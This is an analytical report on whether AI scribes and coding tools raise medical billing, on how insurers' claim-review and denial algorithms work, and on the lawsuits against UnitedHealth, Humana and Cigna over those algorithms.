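But the reported changes in visits explain only part of the gain. If a doctor adds six visits, three at level 5 and three at level 3, the gain is 3 × 2.80 + 3 × 1.30, or about 12 units, and new patients would add slightly more. The other 20 or so units might come from procedures, hospital work, or visits that moved from level 4 to level 5, a shift that a combined count of the two levels would not show. Each estimate has a margin of error, so the sums need not match exactly, but this gap is large.

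The doctors also used the scribe less than one might expect from such a large effect. Once eligible, they averaged 29 AI notes a month and kept the AI note in only 29 percent of sessions. Primary care doctors used the tool about four times as much as other doctors, so if the scribe caused the increase, billed work should have grown most among them. A breakdown of billed work by specialty would help test this, but Aslim and colleagues do not report one.

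The paper asserts that the higher visit levels reflect more care but does not test this. Its introduction says they reflect delivered care "rather than an increase in coding intensity". The results section is more cautious, saying that the shift "need not indicate upcoding" and offering two other explanations. Doctors may previously have billed some visits at too low a level, or they may have used the time they saved to take on harder cases. Either could be true. But if doctors used to bill too low, the same care now carries a higher code and costs the insurer more. That is an increase in coding intensity, even though every new code is correct.

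Aslim and colleagues know how long the recordings lasted, so they could probably check whether visits billed at level 5 became shorter on average. They also have the network's electronic health records, which they plan to analyse more fully, and could probably use them to check whether the extra high-level visits led to more prescriptions, tests or referrals.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found a smaller effect in nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 physicians who adopted a scribe billed 5.8 percent more units of work and saw 2.8 percent more patients than the others. They therefore billed about 2.9 percent more work per visit (1.058 divided by 1.028), which accounts for about half of the gain. The rest came from seeing more patients.

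The second half might come from coding, or from longer visits and additional services. A Jay Holmgren, who led the study, said this remains an open question. The design is also weaker than a staggered rollout because the doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and those who volunteered for a time-saving tool may already have been planning to see more patients.

Insurers denied the adopters' claims no more often than other doctors' claims, which UCSF takes as a sign that the AI notes met insurers' standards. I would be cautious about that conclusion because insurers usually don't read the notes. An office claim normally arrives as codes without the note attached. A count of denials could also miss claims that insurers dispute by downcoding, since they still pay those claims.

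The revenue gains vary a good deal. UCSF values the increase at $3,044 per physician a year at Medicare's 2025 rates. At the same rate per unit, the 35 extra units a month that Aslim and colleagues found would be worth about $13,600 a year, if both studies count units in the same way. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider a month, or about $12,000 a year. These gains include payment for extra visits as well as any effect of higher codes.

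Trilliant Health's study covers a longer period but has the weakest design of the three. It used insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5, the two highest levels, rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by roughly 12 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80 percent by 2024, up from 60.5 percent.

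Most of that period came before scribes were common. The rules for choosing a visit level also changed in 2021. Doctors no longer had to document a detailed history and examination to justify a high level, and the level now depends on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time. That change alone could have moved many visits from level 3 to level 4. Trilliant did not compare the six systems with similar ones that had no scribes. It had earlier found that the share of level 4 visits in physician offices generally rose from 38.5 to 45.0 percent between 2018 and 2023, so much of the rise at the six systems would probably have happened anyway.

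Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024, two years in which the new rules applied. High-level visits by existing patients became more common for every group of diagnoses, with increases ranging from about 2 points for ear diseases to about 16 for "factors influencing health status", a group that includes check-ups. This is somewhat better evidence, but it still lacks a comparison group, and doctors may have taken several years to adjust to the new rules.

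The company thinks better documentation is the likelier explanation, partly because fraud would require a conspiracy among vendors or unrelated health systems. But if several systems buy similar software and all earn more by accepting its suggestions, they can all shift towards higher-paying codes without conspiring.

### Hospital stays

The evidence on hospital stays is weaker than the evidence from the staggered rollout. It comes mainly from Wennberg and colleagues, who analysed claims to Blue Cross insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. They call a stay complex if its DRG includes a complication or major complication, and they exclude DRGs without severity levels. They separated the tenth of hospitals where the share of complex stays grew most from the rest. For births, they separated hospitals where coding of postpartum anaemia grew by at least about 30 percent from those where it grew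 less or fell.

| Share of stays | Second quarter of 2022 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex stays, fastest-growing tenth of hospitals | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex stays, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Births with anaemia coded, high-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Births with a transfusion, high-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Births with anaemia coded, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
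| Births with a transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the high-growth hospitals, anaemia codes tripled, rising by 8.3 points. Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusions there as relatively flat, which slightly understates their growth. Transfusions rose by half, but that was only 0.4 points, too little to account for the increase in anaemia codes.

The high-growth hospitals started well below the others, which suggests that they had been missing diagnoses. A provider-side expert quoted by HFMA (2026), the association of healthcare finance managers, likewise attributed the rise to more accurate documentation. Catching up would explain about half of the rise. If these hospitals had only matched the others, they would have coded anaemia in about 8 percent of births. They reached 12.3 percent, although their transfusion rate ended up almost the same as everyone else's. Similarly,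 for complex stays, the fastest-growing hospitals started 4.4 points below the rest and finished 4.4 points above.

That comparison has a problem, however, because Wennberg and colleagues chose the hospitals by how much their coding had grown. This method tends to pick out hospitals whose figures were, by chance, unusually low at the start or unusually high at the end. A hospital needed only 250 births over three years, or about 21 a quarter, to enter the anaemia comparison, so chance could matter quite a lot at the smaller ones.

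Chance probably does not explain the whole pattern. The share of complex stays at the fastest-growing hospitals climbed fairly steadily over the three years, instead of jumping only at the end. Across all maternity hospitals, where the result does not depend on how the hospitals were grouped, anaemia codes rose from 6.8 to 9.3 percent of births while transfusions rose from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Coding seems to have grown faster than this treatment, though by much less than the figures for the high-growth hospitals suggest.

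Wennberg and colleagues did not observe which hospitals used AI, so it is unclear whether AI caused the growth. They infer a connection from the timing, surveys of adoption, and a list of press releases by vendors and health systems. One of those surveys found that nearly a third of American hospitals used generative AI in 2024. If the same was true of the hospitals in the study, most of the ones with AI must have been outside the fastest-growing tenth. Some may have used it for other purposes, but having AI was evidently not enough to put a hospital in that group.

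The timing doesn't fit well either. The analysis treats 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before AI use became significant. Yet by the last quarter of 2023, the share of complex stays at the fastest-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2 percent, and more than half of the total increase had occurred. Some hospitals installed these tools in 2023, but an older method, such as hiring more documentation specialists, could have produced the same early rise. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee reports a similar pattern. Its costs for a blood problem in new mothers rose by more than $2.6 million from 2021 to 2024, while the expected treatments stayed relatively flat. That period also begins before most hospitals had the new tools.

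A hospital could see a sudden jump in diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss without any AI, just by starting to review its maternity records. According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a commentary in the medical coding trade press, not every hospital's documentation department reviews these records, but those that do often find this anaemia, especially after caesareans.

Wennberg and colleagues chose transfusions as their measure of treatment because insurance claims record them reliably. But milder anaemia needs no transfusion, so if a hospital begins to record such cases after ignoring them before, its anaemia codes will rise without a rise in transfusions, even if every code is right.

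### The audit

One Blue Cross insurer audited maternity charts at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. Anaemia codes there rose from 2.9 percent of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. An obstetrician working with the insurer found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

This is the strongest evidence of actual upcoding in the Blue Cross work because it compares the code with the patient's record. If the audited cases were typical, the diagnosis was valid in less than 4.7 percent of maternity stays (a fifth of 23.5 percent), so most of the increase was unsupported and fuller documentation of real illness could not explain it.

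The audit still covers only one hospital system, chosen because its figures were extreme, and the insurer that ran the audit pays the bills. Wennberg and colleagues do not report how many charts the insurer examined or which criteria it applied. They also give no audit result for 2022, so the hospital's anaemia codes may have been just as unreliable when it used far fewer of them. The audit also does not establish that software proposed the codes.

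### How much money is at stake

Wennberg and colleagues estimate that coding explains about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. They calculated what the later stays would have cost if the mix of complex and simple stays had not changed since 2022–2023, and attributed the difference to coding. This method sensibly excludes price increases, but it counts every increase in complexity as coding, including any caused by patients being sicker.

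The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release about the same research, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, says that about $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide "may be tied to" AI-enabled coding. The association presents this link only as a possibility. The analysis by Wennberg and colleagues covers only hospital stays, so it doesn't support the larger, outpatient figure.

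Sources differ on the period that one of the smaller sums covers. Wennberg and colleagues attribute $22 million to anaemia codes in maternity care over the period they studied. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's article for the public, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the same $22 million as the cost for one year.

In September 2026 the association published a new estimate that more complex hospital stays added $942 million to Blue Cross companies' costs in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Reuters). About $653 million of that came from secondary diagnoses. The Blue Cross companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $5 per person a year.

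In the new analysis, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage among patients having major bowel surgery rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of too much acid in the body rose by 33 percent. Claims also listed anaemia more often, but blood transfusions did not increase.

The association argued that such diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value and are therefore "particularly well-suited for detection by AI tools", according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), a news article that quotes the analysis. This argument is more specific than the one about timing, because if AI is responsible, diagnoses that software can read off a blood test should grow faster than those that require a doctor's judgment. The rise in acid diagnoses fits that prediction, but the larger rise in intestinal blockages fits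 it less well, since doctors generally diagnose a blockage from symptoms and scans. A systematic comparison of the two kinds of diagnosis would be more convincing than a few examples.

The association's own officials are more careful than some of the headlines. Luke Chalker, who oversees its data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" and that AI appeared to play a role. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, accepted that there might be "an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding with the help of technology was likelier. Hashmi asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge from the other. One may well have changed its coding, but that doesn't show which hospital's codes are more accurate.

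### What hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association rejects the accusation. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that hospital patients are older and have more chronic disease than they used to, and that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, leaving hospitals with the harder ones. It also cites changes in the coding rules and the legal duties and internal audits that are supposed to keep codes accurate.

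The move to outpatient care plausibly explains part of the rise in complex stays at ordinary hospitals. When a hospital stops admitting people for simple operations, its remaining patients are sicker on average, even though no individual is sicker. This doesn't explain the maternity figures, because most births still take place in hospital. An ageing population also can't explain why anaemia codes tripled in three years at one group of maternity hospitals and hardly changed at the others.

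The association also cites its finding that hospitals' case-mix index rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024, and describes the index as a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index is the average DRG weight of a hospital's stays, and the DRG depends on the codes the hospital reports. The index would also rise if hospitals coded more complications for the same patients, so it can't show whether patients became sicker or coding became more intense.

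According to the fact sheet, human validation remains essential when hospitals use AI. Doctors are responsible for the notes they sign, but the protection this gives depends on how carefully people check. Doctors accepted a high and rising share of the Abridge scribe's text, which is some reason to doubt that they check carefully, though that study covered notes and not hospital codes.

Hospitals also accuse insurers of hypocrisy, since many of the companies that downcode providers' claims also profit from recording more diagnoses in Medicare Advantage. The accusation has some merit, as MedPAC's estimates of Medicare Advantage coding show, but it is irrelevant to whether a particular hospital's anaemia codes are correct.

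The companies that sell the software say instead that it corrects years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). This is plausible and consistent with the low starting point of the high-growth hospitals.

Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University quoted in Bot Mutiny, thinks that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had failed to record, but that some "clinically just don't really matter" and raise the payment anyway. This seems to me the most important possibility to consider.

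Coding a true diagnosis that did not change the patient's care is not upcoding, so an auditor would accept it. But DRG payments are higher for stays with complications on the assumption that those stays cost more to provide, so the insurer would pay more for the same care.

### How to tell upcoding from correct coding

Insurance claims alone will not settle the dispute, because they contain the codes in question and only some of the treatment. Laboratory results and charts would help a great deal more. Postpartum anaemia is a convenient test case, since hospitals often measure haemoglobin after a birth, whether or not anyone later codes anaemia. The competing explanations predict different results:

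| Why anaemia codes rose | Haemoglobin among all new mothers | Charts of the additional mothers coded as anaemic |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers became sicker | Lower than before | Meet the clinical criteria |
| Hospitals record cases they used to miss | About the same | Meet the clinical criteria |
| Hospitals upcode | About the same | Often fail the clinical criteria |

Researchers would need a random sample of charts from before and after the change, including charts with no anaemia code. Without the uncoded charts, they could count the false diagnoses but not the true ones that a hospital had missed. The reviewers should agree on the criteria in advance and not know whether a hospital used AI. Ideally, they would not work for insurers or hospitals.

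Identifying Whaley's true but unimportant diagnoses requires a further check. Reviewers could record whether staff responded to the anaemia, such as by giving iron, repeating a test or keeping the mother in hospital longer. If staff did nothing in a growing share of cases, the extra payment would be hard to justify even where the diagnosis was accurate.

To find out whether AI was responsible, researchers would also need to know when each hospital switched on its software, which diagnoses the software suggested, and which of those the doctor accepted. They could then compare hospitals before and after adoption with others that had not yet adopted, much as Aslim and colleagues did for doctors. Random assignment would be better still, because a hospital might hire more documentation specialists when it buys the software. It is feasible at least for scribes, since Aslim and colleagues cite a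 2025 randomized trial of their effect on clinicians' well-being.

The best evidence for office visits would be the recordings themselves. Independent coders could listen to a sample of visits, choose the level that each conversation supports, and compare it with the level on the bill. Trilliant Health argues that scribes make such audits easy because they leave a digital record of every visit, but that record may not last long enough. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, so an auditor who arrived a year later would have to rely on the note.

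## How do insurers' denial algorithms work?

Insurers use software to review the requests and bills that providers send them. Critics call many of these tools "denial algorithms", but they range from simple lists of rules that a clerk could apply by hand to the newest tools, language models that read medical records. Insurers maintain that the tools only approve requests or guide their staff, and that clinicians make every denial on medical grounds. Even if that is true, it may offer patients little protection, depending on what the clinician reads before signing. An insurer can also use an accurate prediction to refuse care that a patient needs.

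### Rule lists

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks claims after the patient has been treated. It compares the diagnosis code on the claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for that procedure. If the diagnosis is on the list, the claim goes through. If not, it joins a batch of proposed denials for a company doctor to sign. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's record.

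Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it gets doctors paid faster for common, inexpensive services. Cigna also said that PxDx doesn't block care, because the patient has already received it. That is correct, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

Suppose a doctor orders a vitamin D test for a woman whose bowel disease stops her from absorbing the vitamin, but enters only "fatigue" on the claim. If the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses for the test includes the bowel disease but not fatigue, the software correctly finds a mismatch, and the insurer refuses to pay for a test that it covers for her condition. Anyone who opened her medical record would see that the claim left out the bowel disease.

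Another company has faced the same complaint as Cigna. According to KFF, the Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing the medical need for each one. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients.

### Forecasts of how long a patient will need care

naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, manages care after a hospital stay for several Medicare Advantage insurers. Its nH Predict tool forecasts how long a patient will need that care, for example in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover with nursing and physical therapy. According to a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT, the tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients. The main output is a number of days. A naviHealth coordinator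 may have the forecast while the patient is still in hospital, but by the insurers' account a doctor must sign any decision to stop paying.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019. nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days based on the experience of "similar patients". According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth denied coverage on day 17.

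Suppose an insurer treats such a forecast as a limit. Ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 30 days, and the tool correctly predicts their average of 16.6. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, six patients are unaffected, and the other four lose 1, 3, 7 and 13 days. Even though the prediction was accurate, the patient who needed 30 days loses more than 40 percent of her care.

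The insurer now pays for an average of 14.2 days per patient, because the limit shortens the long stays without lengthening the short ones. If the developer then trained a new version on these shortened stays, it would forecast 14.2 days, and a limit of 14 days would lower the average to 12.7. This loop is hypothetical, but Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions could entrench the insurer's past mistakes.

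Medicare covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, with a charge to the patient after day 20, as long as the patient still needs skilled care. A forecast of 16.6 days would be a sensible reason to examine the patient around then. A February 2024 CMS memo allows insurers to use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but requires them to base the coverage decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

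The software may also lack the most important information about a patient. Tools that assess when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data about the help available at home, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Two patients who walk equally well may not be equally safe at home if only one has a daughter who can help her up the stairs.

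### Scores that pick bills for audit

Scoring tools flag claims for closer review. A typical tool compares the codes on a claim and the provider's past billing with what is usual for similar patients, then gives unusual claims a higher score. An auditor can then request the records for the highest-scoring claims and decide whether the records support the codes.

The best count of these tools comes from a survey of 93 insurers by regulators in 16 states. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 39 of the 76 insurers selling individual plans were using or considering AI to detect fraud by providers. Some insurers mentioned upcoding as one of the patterns they look for. Twenty-nine of the 76 reported another use, clearing ordinary claims without human review.

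Suppose 10 percent of all hospital claims contain an unsupported code, compared with 40 percent of the claims a tool flags. An auditor who reads flagged charts will find four times as many errors as one who reads the same number of charts at random. But if the insurer cuts the payment on every flagged claim without opening the chart, as in automatic downcoding, six out of ten cuts will be wrong. A hospital that takes the most difficult births would probably suffer more than most, because its claims look unusual for a good reason.

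### Language models that compare a record with a policy

Language models can do some of the reading that insurers used to leave to nurses and doctors. The model receives the insurer's coverage policy and the records the provider sent. It checks the records against each requirement in the policy and lists those the patient seems to meet, sometimes with a recommended decision or a draft letter. A nurse or doctor then reviews the result. Insurers in the regulators' survey mentioned scanning records for clinical criteria and extracting information from scanned documents, although some of these tools may not be language models.

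Suppose a policy covers a knee scan only after six weeks of physical therapy. The patient completed the therapy at another clinic, and the records her doctor sent don't mention it. The model correctly flags the file as containing no evidence of therapy. If the reviewer takes this to mean that she had none, the insurer will deny a scan that its policy covers, though a call to her doctor would have corrected the mistake.

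Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI summary that recommends denial. They acknowledge that this would reduce the time saved.

In a test from May 2026, AI agents were still poor at handling an entire insurer review on their own. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026; also written CHI-Bench) tested 30 combinations of model and agent software on 75 simulated cases, 25 of which were insurer reviews. For each review, the agent had to take in a request, find the relevant policy in a handbook of 1,290 documents, carry the case through the nurse's and doctor's stages, and issue a decision. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3 percent of the insurer reviews. Its results were consistent, with 40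 percent of the reviews completed on all three attempts.

A case fails if any single check fails, so not all of the remaining 59 percent were wrong coverage decisions. Across all the cases, including those on the provider's side and in follow-up care, errors in medical or procedural judgment accounted for 35 percent of failures. In another 23 percent, the agent never took a required final step, and in 13 percent it broke the policy, mostly by misreading the text.

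Chen and colleagues also had a provider's agent and an insurer's agent, both running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, work together on 23 requests. The agents completed none correctly, mostly because the insurer's agent did not finish the doctor's decision. The same model had completed 30 percent of these cases when it handled only the provider's side.

Newer models have come out since, so today's agents probably do better. Chen and colleagues also did not measure how well human reviewers do on all the tasks, which makes it hard to know how far behind the agents were.

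### What the clinician's signature is worth

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three insurers that the Senate staff investigated, said that their automation could only approve requests and that people reviewed the rest. The regulators' survey fits this account fairly well. Among insurers selling individual plans, 52 reported using AI to approve prior authorizations and only nine reported using it to deny them.

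But software that can only approve still determines which patients face a human review, and the insurer chooses how cautious to make it. In 2019 CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model that predicted whether its staff would approve a stay in a hospital or other facility. CVS compared two settings for its Medicare Advantage members:

| Setting | "Mistaken" approvals | Expected net effect for CVS |
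|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximize automatic approvals | 2.1% | loss of more than $400,000 |

Even at the cautious setting, the rate of mistaken approvals was 5.2 percent for care after a hospital stay, compared with 0.5 percent for hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage admissions overall, but only 2 percent of those for care after a hospital stay. Patients who needed rehabilitation would therefore have been more likely to have a person review their case. CVS did not use the model for actual decisions until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

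CVS counted a model's approval as a mistake if its own staff would have refused the request, even if the staff would have been wrong. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites a federal audit of a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019, which found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would make no mistakes in the insurer's tests, but 13 percent of its denials would be wrong.

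CVS had a strong financial reason to be cautious about approvals. In October 2022 it estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 per admission. Its 225,000 denials of such admissions had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 per denial. These figures cover all of CVS's insurance business, not just Medicare Advantage. Some of the denied care was presumably unnecessary, but the difference in savings explains why CVS would rather pay for many extra reviews than approve one expensive stay by mistake.

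Reviewers at CVS could see the software's recommendations, though the company says it did not direct reviewers to read or rely on them. The Senate report also cites press accounts that UnitedHealthcare's performance goals required reviewers to follow an algorithm's recommendations closely. A reviewer with such a goal has a personal reason not to disagree with the software, so the reviewer's signature provides little independent protection.

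### Denials before and after automation

The Senate staff obtained figures, which insurers did not have to publish at the time, on how often insurers denied requests to admit Medicare Advantage members to facilities for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these requests rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all kinds of care hardly changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the public totals did not show the increase.

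The increase was steepest for skilled nursing facilities:

| Denial rate, skilled nursing facilities | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare began moving this work to naviHealth in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year under the new arrangement. It was also testing other software, including a model that sorted requests into automatic approvals and human reviews. In early tests of that model, reviews were faster and denials increased. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but a fair test would also count the evidence for approval that those reviewers had missed.

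The timing suggests that automation contributed to the increase, but the other two insurers' denial rates make this less clear. Humana had used naviHealth for some of this care since 2017, yet it denied a slightly smaller share of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied a larger share than UnitedHealthcare every year. UnitedHealthcare's own rate had already tripled in 2020, before it handed the work to naviHealth. Perhaps UnitedHealthcare had decided to become stricter, like its competitors, and used naviHealth to do so.

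The figures also leave out the most criticized use of nH Predict, because they count refused admissions and the tool mainly forecast how long a stay should last. If the insurer approved a patient's admission and then stopped coverage on day 17, that would not appear as a denial in the table. UnitedHealthcare says that nH Predict never decided admissions, although STAT reported that naviHealth used it for them too.

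Denials can rise without new software. At long-term acute care hospitals, which treat people who remain critically ill for a long time, Humana's denial rate rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. The increase followed training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals and taught reviewers how to explain denials. Humana's rate was already 57.3 percent in 2019, before it relaxed some of its rules during the pandemic. The Senate report emphasizes the 54 percent increase from 2020, but the rate rose only 4.1 percentage points from 2019.

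CVS used AI to shorten or avoid stays in skilled nursing facilities. In April 2021, under pressure to find savings for its Medicare Advantage plans, it adopted a product called Post-Acute Analytics, which monitored patients in real time to reduce spending on these stays. CVS at first expected to save $10 million to $15 million over three years. By November it had raised its forecast of savings to $77.3 million for an expanded version. CVS ended the programme in 2023.

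UnitedHealthcare staff also discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. The stated aim was to make the correct decision early so that it would not be overturned later. This would help patients whose cases the software flagged, but few patients appeal, and those who would not appeal a wrongful denial might not get a second review. CVS planned a similar model in 2020 but did not use it.

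Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may refuse care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. Many insurers also pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions, according to KFF. The pledge added little for Medicare Advantage members, because the rules already required this review. Overall denial rates can't show whether care after a hospital stay has become easier to get, for the same reason that they didn't reveal UnitedHealthcare's increase. In August 2024, CMS proposed collecting figures for each type of service, which would show such changes.

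### How many insurers use these tools

The broadest source is the regulators' 2024 survey of 93 insurers, 84 percent of which said they used AI for something. Summaries of the survey give very different figures for prior authorization. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 68 percent of insurers selling individual plans were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations. Mello and colleagues say that 37 percent of insurers reported using AI for prior authorization. The lower figure is a better guide to actual use that year because the higher one includes insurers that were only exploring AI.

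The survey also counted some older statistical methods as AI. It covered individual, employer and student plans but not Medicare Advantage, so it does not show how common the tools are in the programme that the Senate staff investigated.

Most insurers said they test their models, but of the 84 that answered, 15 did not document their models' accuracy and 25 did not audit them. Humphreys reports the companies' own answers, and the memo contains no error rates.

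Mello and colleagues don't provide error rates for insurers' tools either. BenefitsPRO (2026) describes their work, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2026, as an evaluation of 21 AI tools. According to their summary, the researchers reviewed what vendors offer online and drew on ethical assessments of tools for providers at Stanford's health system. They found that some staff who prepared insurance requests there had a very limited understanding of generative AI. They suspect that insurers' claims staff, who often work under extreme time pressure, do too. This is plausible, but they did not observe it at an insurer.

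They also see benefits. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 93 percent of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, so software that immediately approved the obvious cases would spare many patients a wait. Insurers complain that critics treat them unfairly, but Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers have not released the data that could show whether AI benefits their members.

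### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare is now testing AI-assisted prior authorization too. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction (WISeR) model, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS hired technology companies to review a short list of treatments it considers prone to overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A provider can request approval in advance or have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The companies may use AI, but CMS requires a clinician to make any recommendation against payment.

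CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves when the company's review prevents care it judges inappropriate, and adjusts the payment for the quality of the company's work. If the share were 10 percent, refusing a $20,000 implant would earn the company $2,000 before adjustments, and approving it would earn nothing. A Medicare Advantage insurer has a stronger incentive to refuse, since it generally keeps the whole saving, but it also risks losing the member to a competitor. Patients in the trial did not choose the company that reviews their care and can't switch to another.

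CMS will not be able to tell from the savings whether the trial works, because Medicare saves as much by refusing a useful operation as a useless one. CMS could learn more by having independent doctors judge a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and by checking whether the patients later needed the treatment anyway.

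## What have the lawsuits over denial algorithms shown?

Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Humana over nH Predict, which forecasts how long a patient will need care, and Cigna over PxDx, which checks claims against a list of accepted diagnoses. In the main rulings so far, courts have decided only whether the suits may continue and which documents an insurer must hand over, not whether software wrongly denied anyone care. When asked to dismiss a suit, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and considers whether the law would offer a remedy, so the claims in a suit that survives are still unproved.

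### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The estate of Gene Lokken, who had been in one of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, is the lead plaintiff in a suit filed against the company in November 2023. The other plaintiffs are members or represent members who have died. Each member had sought care after a serious illness or injury, and UnitedHealth eventually refused to cover it. Many paid for further care themselves, and others went without. The plaintiffs blame the denials for worsening injuries and some deaths. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, followed its estimates regardless of what the patient's doctor recommended, and threatened to fire employees who deviated from the estimates.

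The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth made appeals pointless. They say that a patient who won an appeal would immediately receive another denial, and that if an appeal neared the last stage, UnitedHealth would pay, which ended the matter before it could reach a court.

A Medicare patient must normally complete four stages of appeal before suing: two reviews by an independent organization, a hearing before an administrative law judge, and a hearing before the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them from this requirement in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because, if their allegations were true, almost nobody could finish the process, and a later payment could not undo the harm to someone who had gone without care.

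UnitedHealth's other objection was that federal Medicare rules override state laws that regulate the same matters in Medicare Advantage. Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims on this ground, including one that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith. Deciding that claim would have required the court to judge whether the denials were reasonable, and federal rules already govern how insurers make coverage decisions.

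The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the implied duty to deal fairly. Both rely on UnitedHealth's promise in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The court can compare the company's conduct with that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

This makes the case much narrower than the publicity suggests. The plaintiffs could win without proving that anyone needed more care, and they could lose even if many denials were wrong, as long as doctors made the decisions. An insurer could probably avoid similar suits by disclosing in its plan documents that it uses software, though Medicare would still require it to consider each patient individually.

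UnitedHealth argues that doctors did make the decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict helps staff plan for a patient's discharge, such as by arranging care at home. The company says its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who, it says, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast. Tunheim's ruling had recorded UnitedHealth as denying "any use" of nH Predict, but in the later brief the company denies only that it uses the tool to refuse care.

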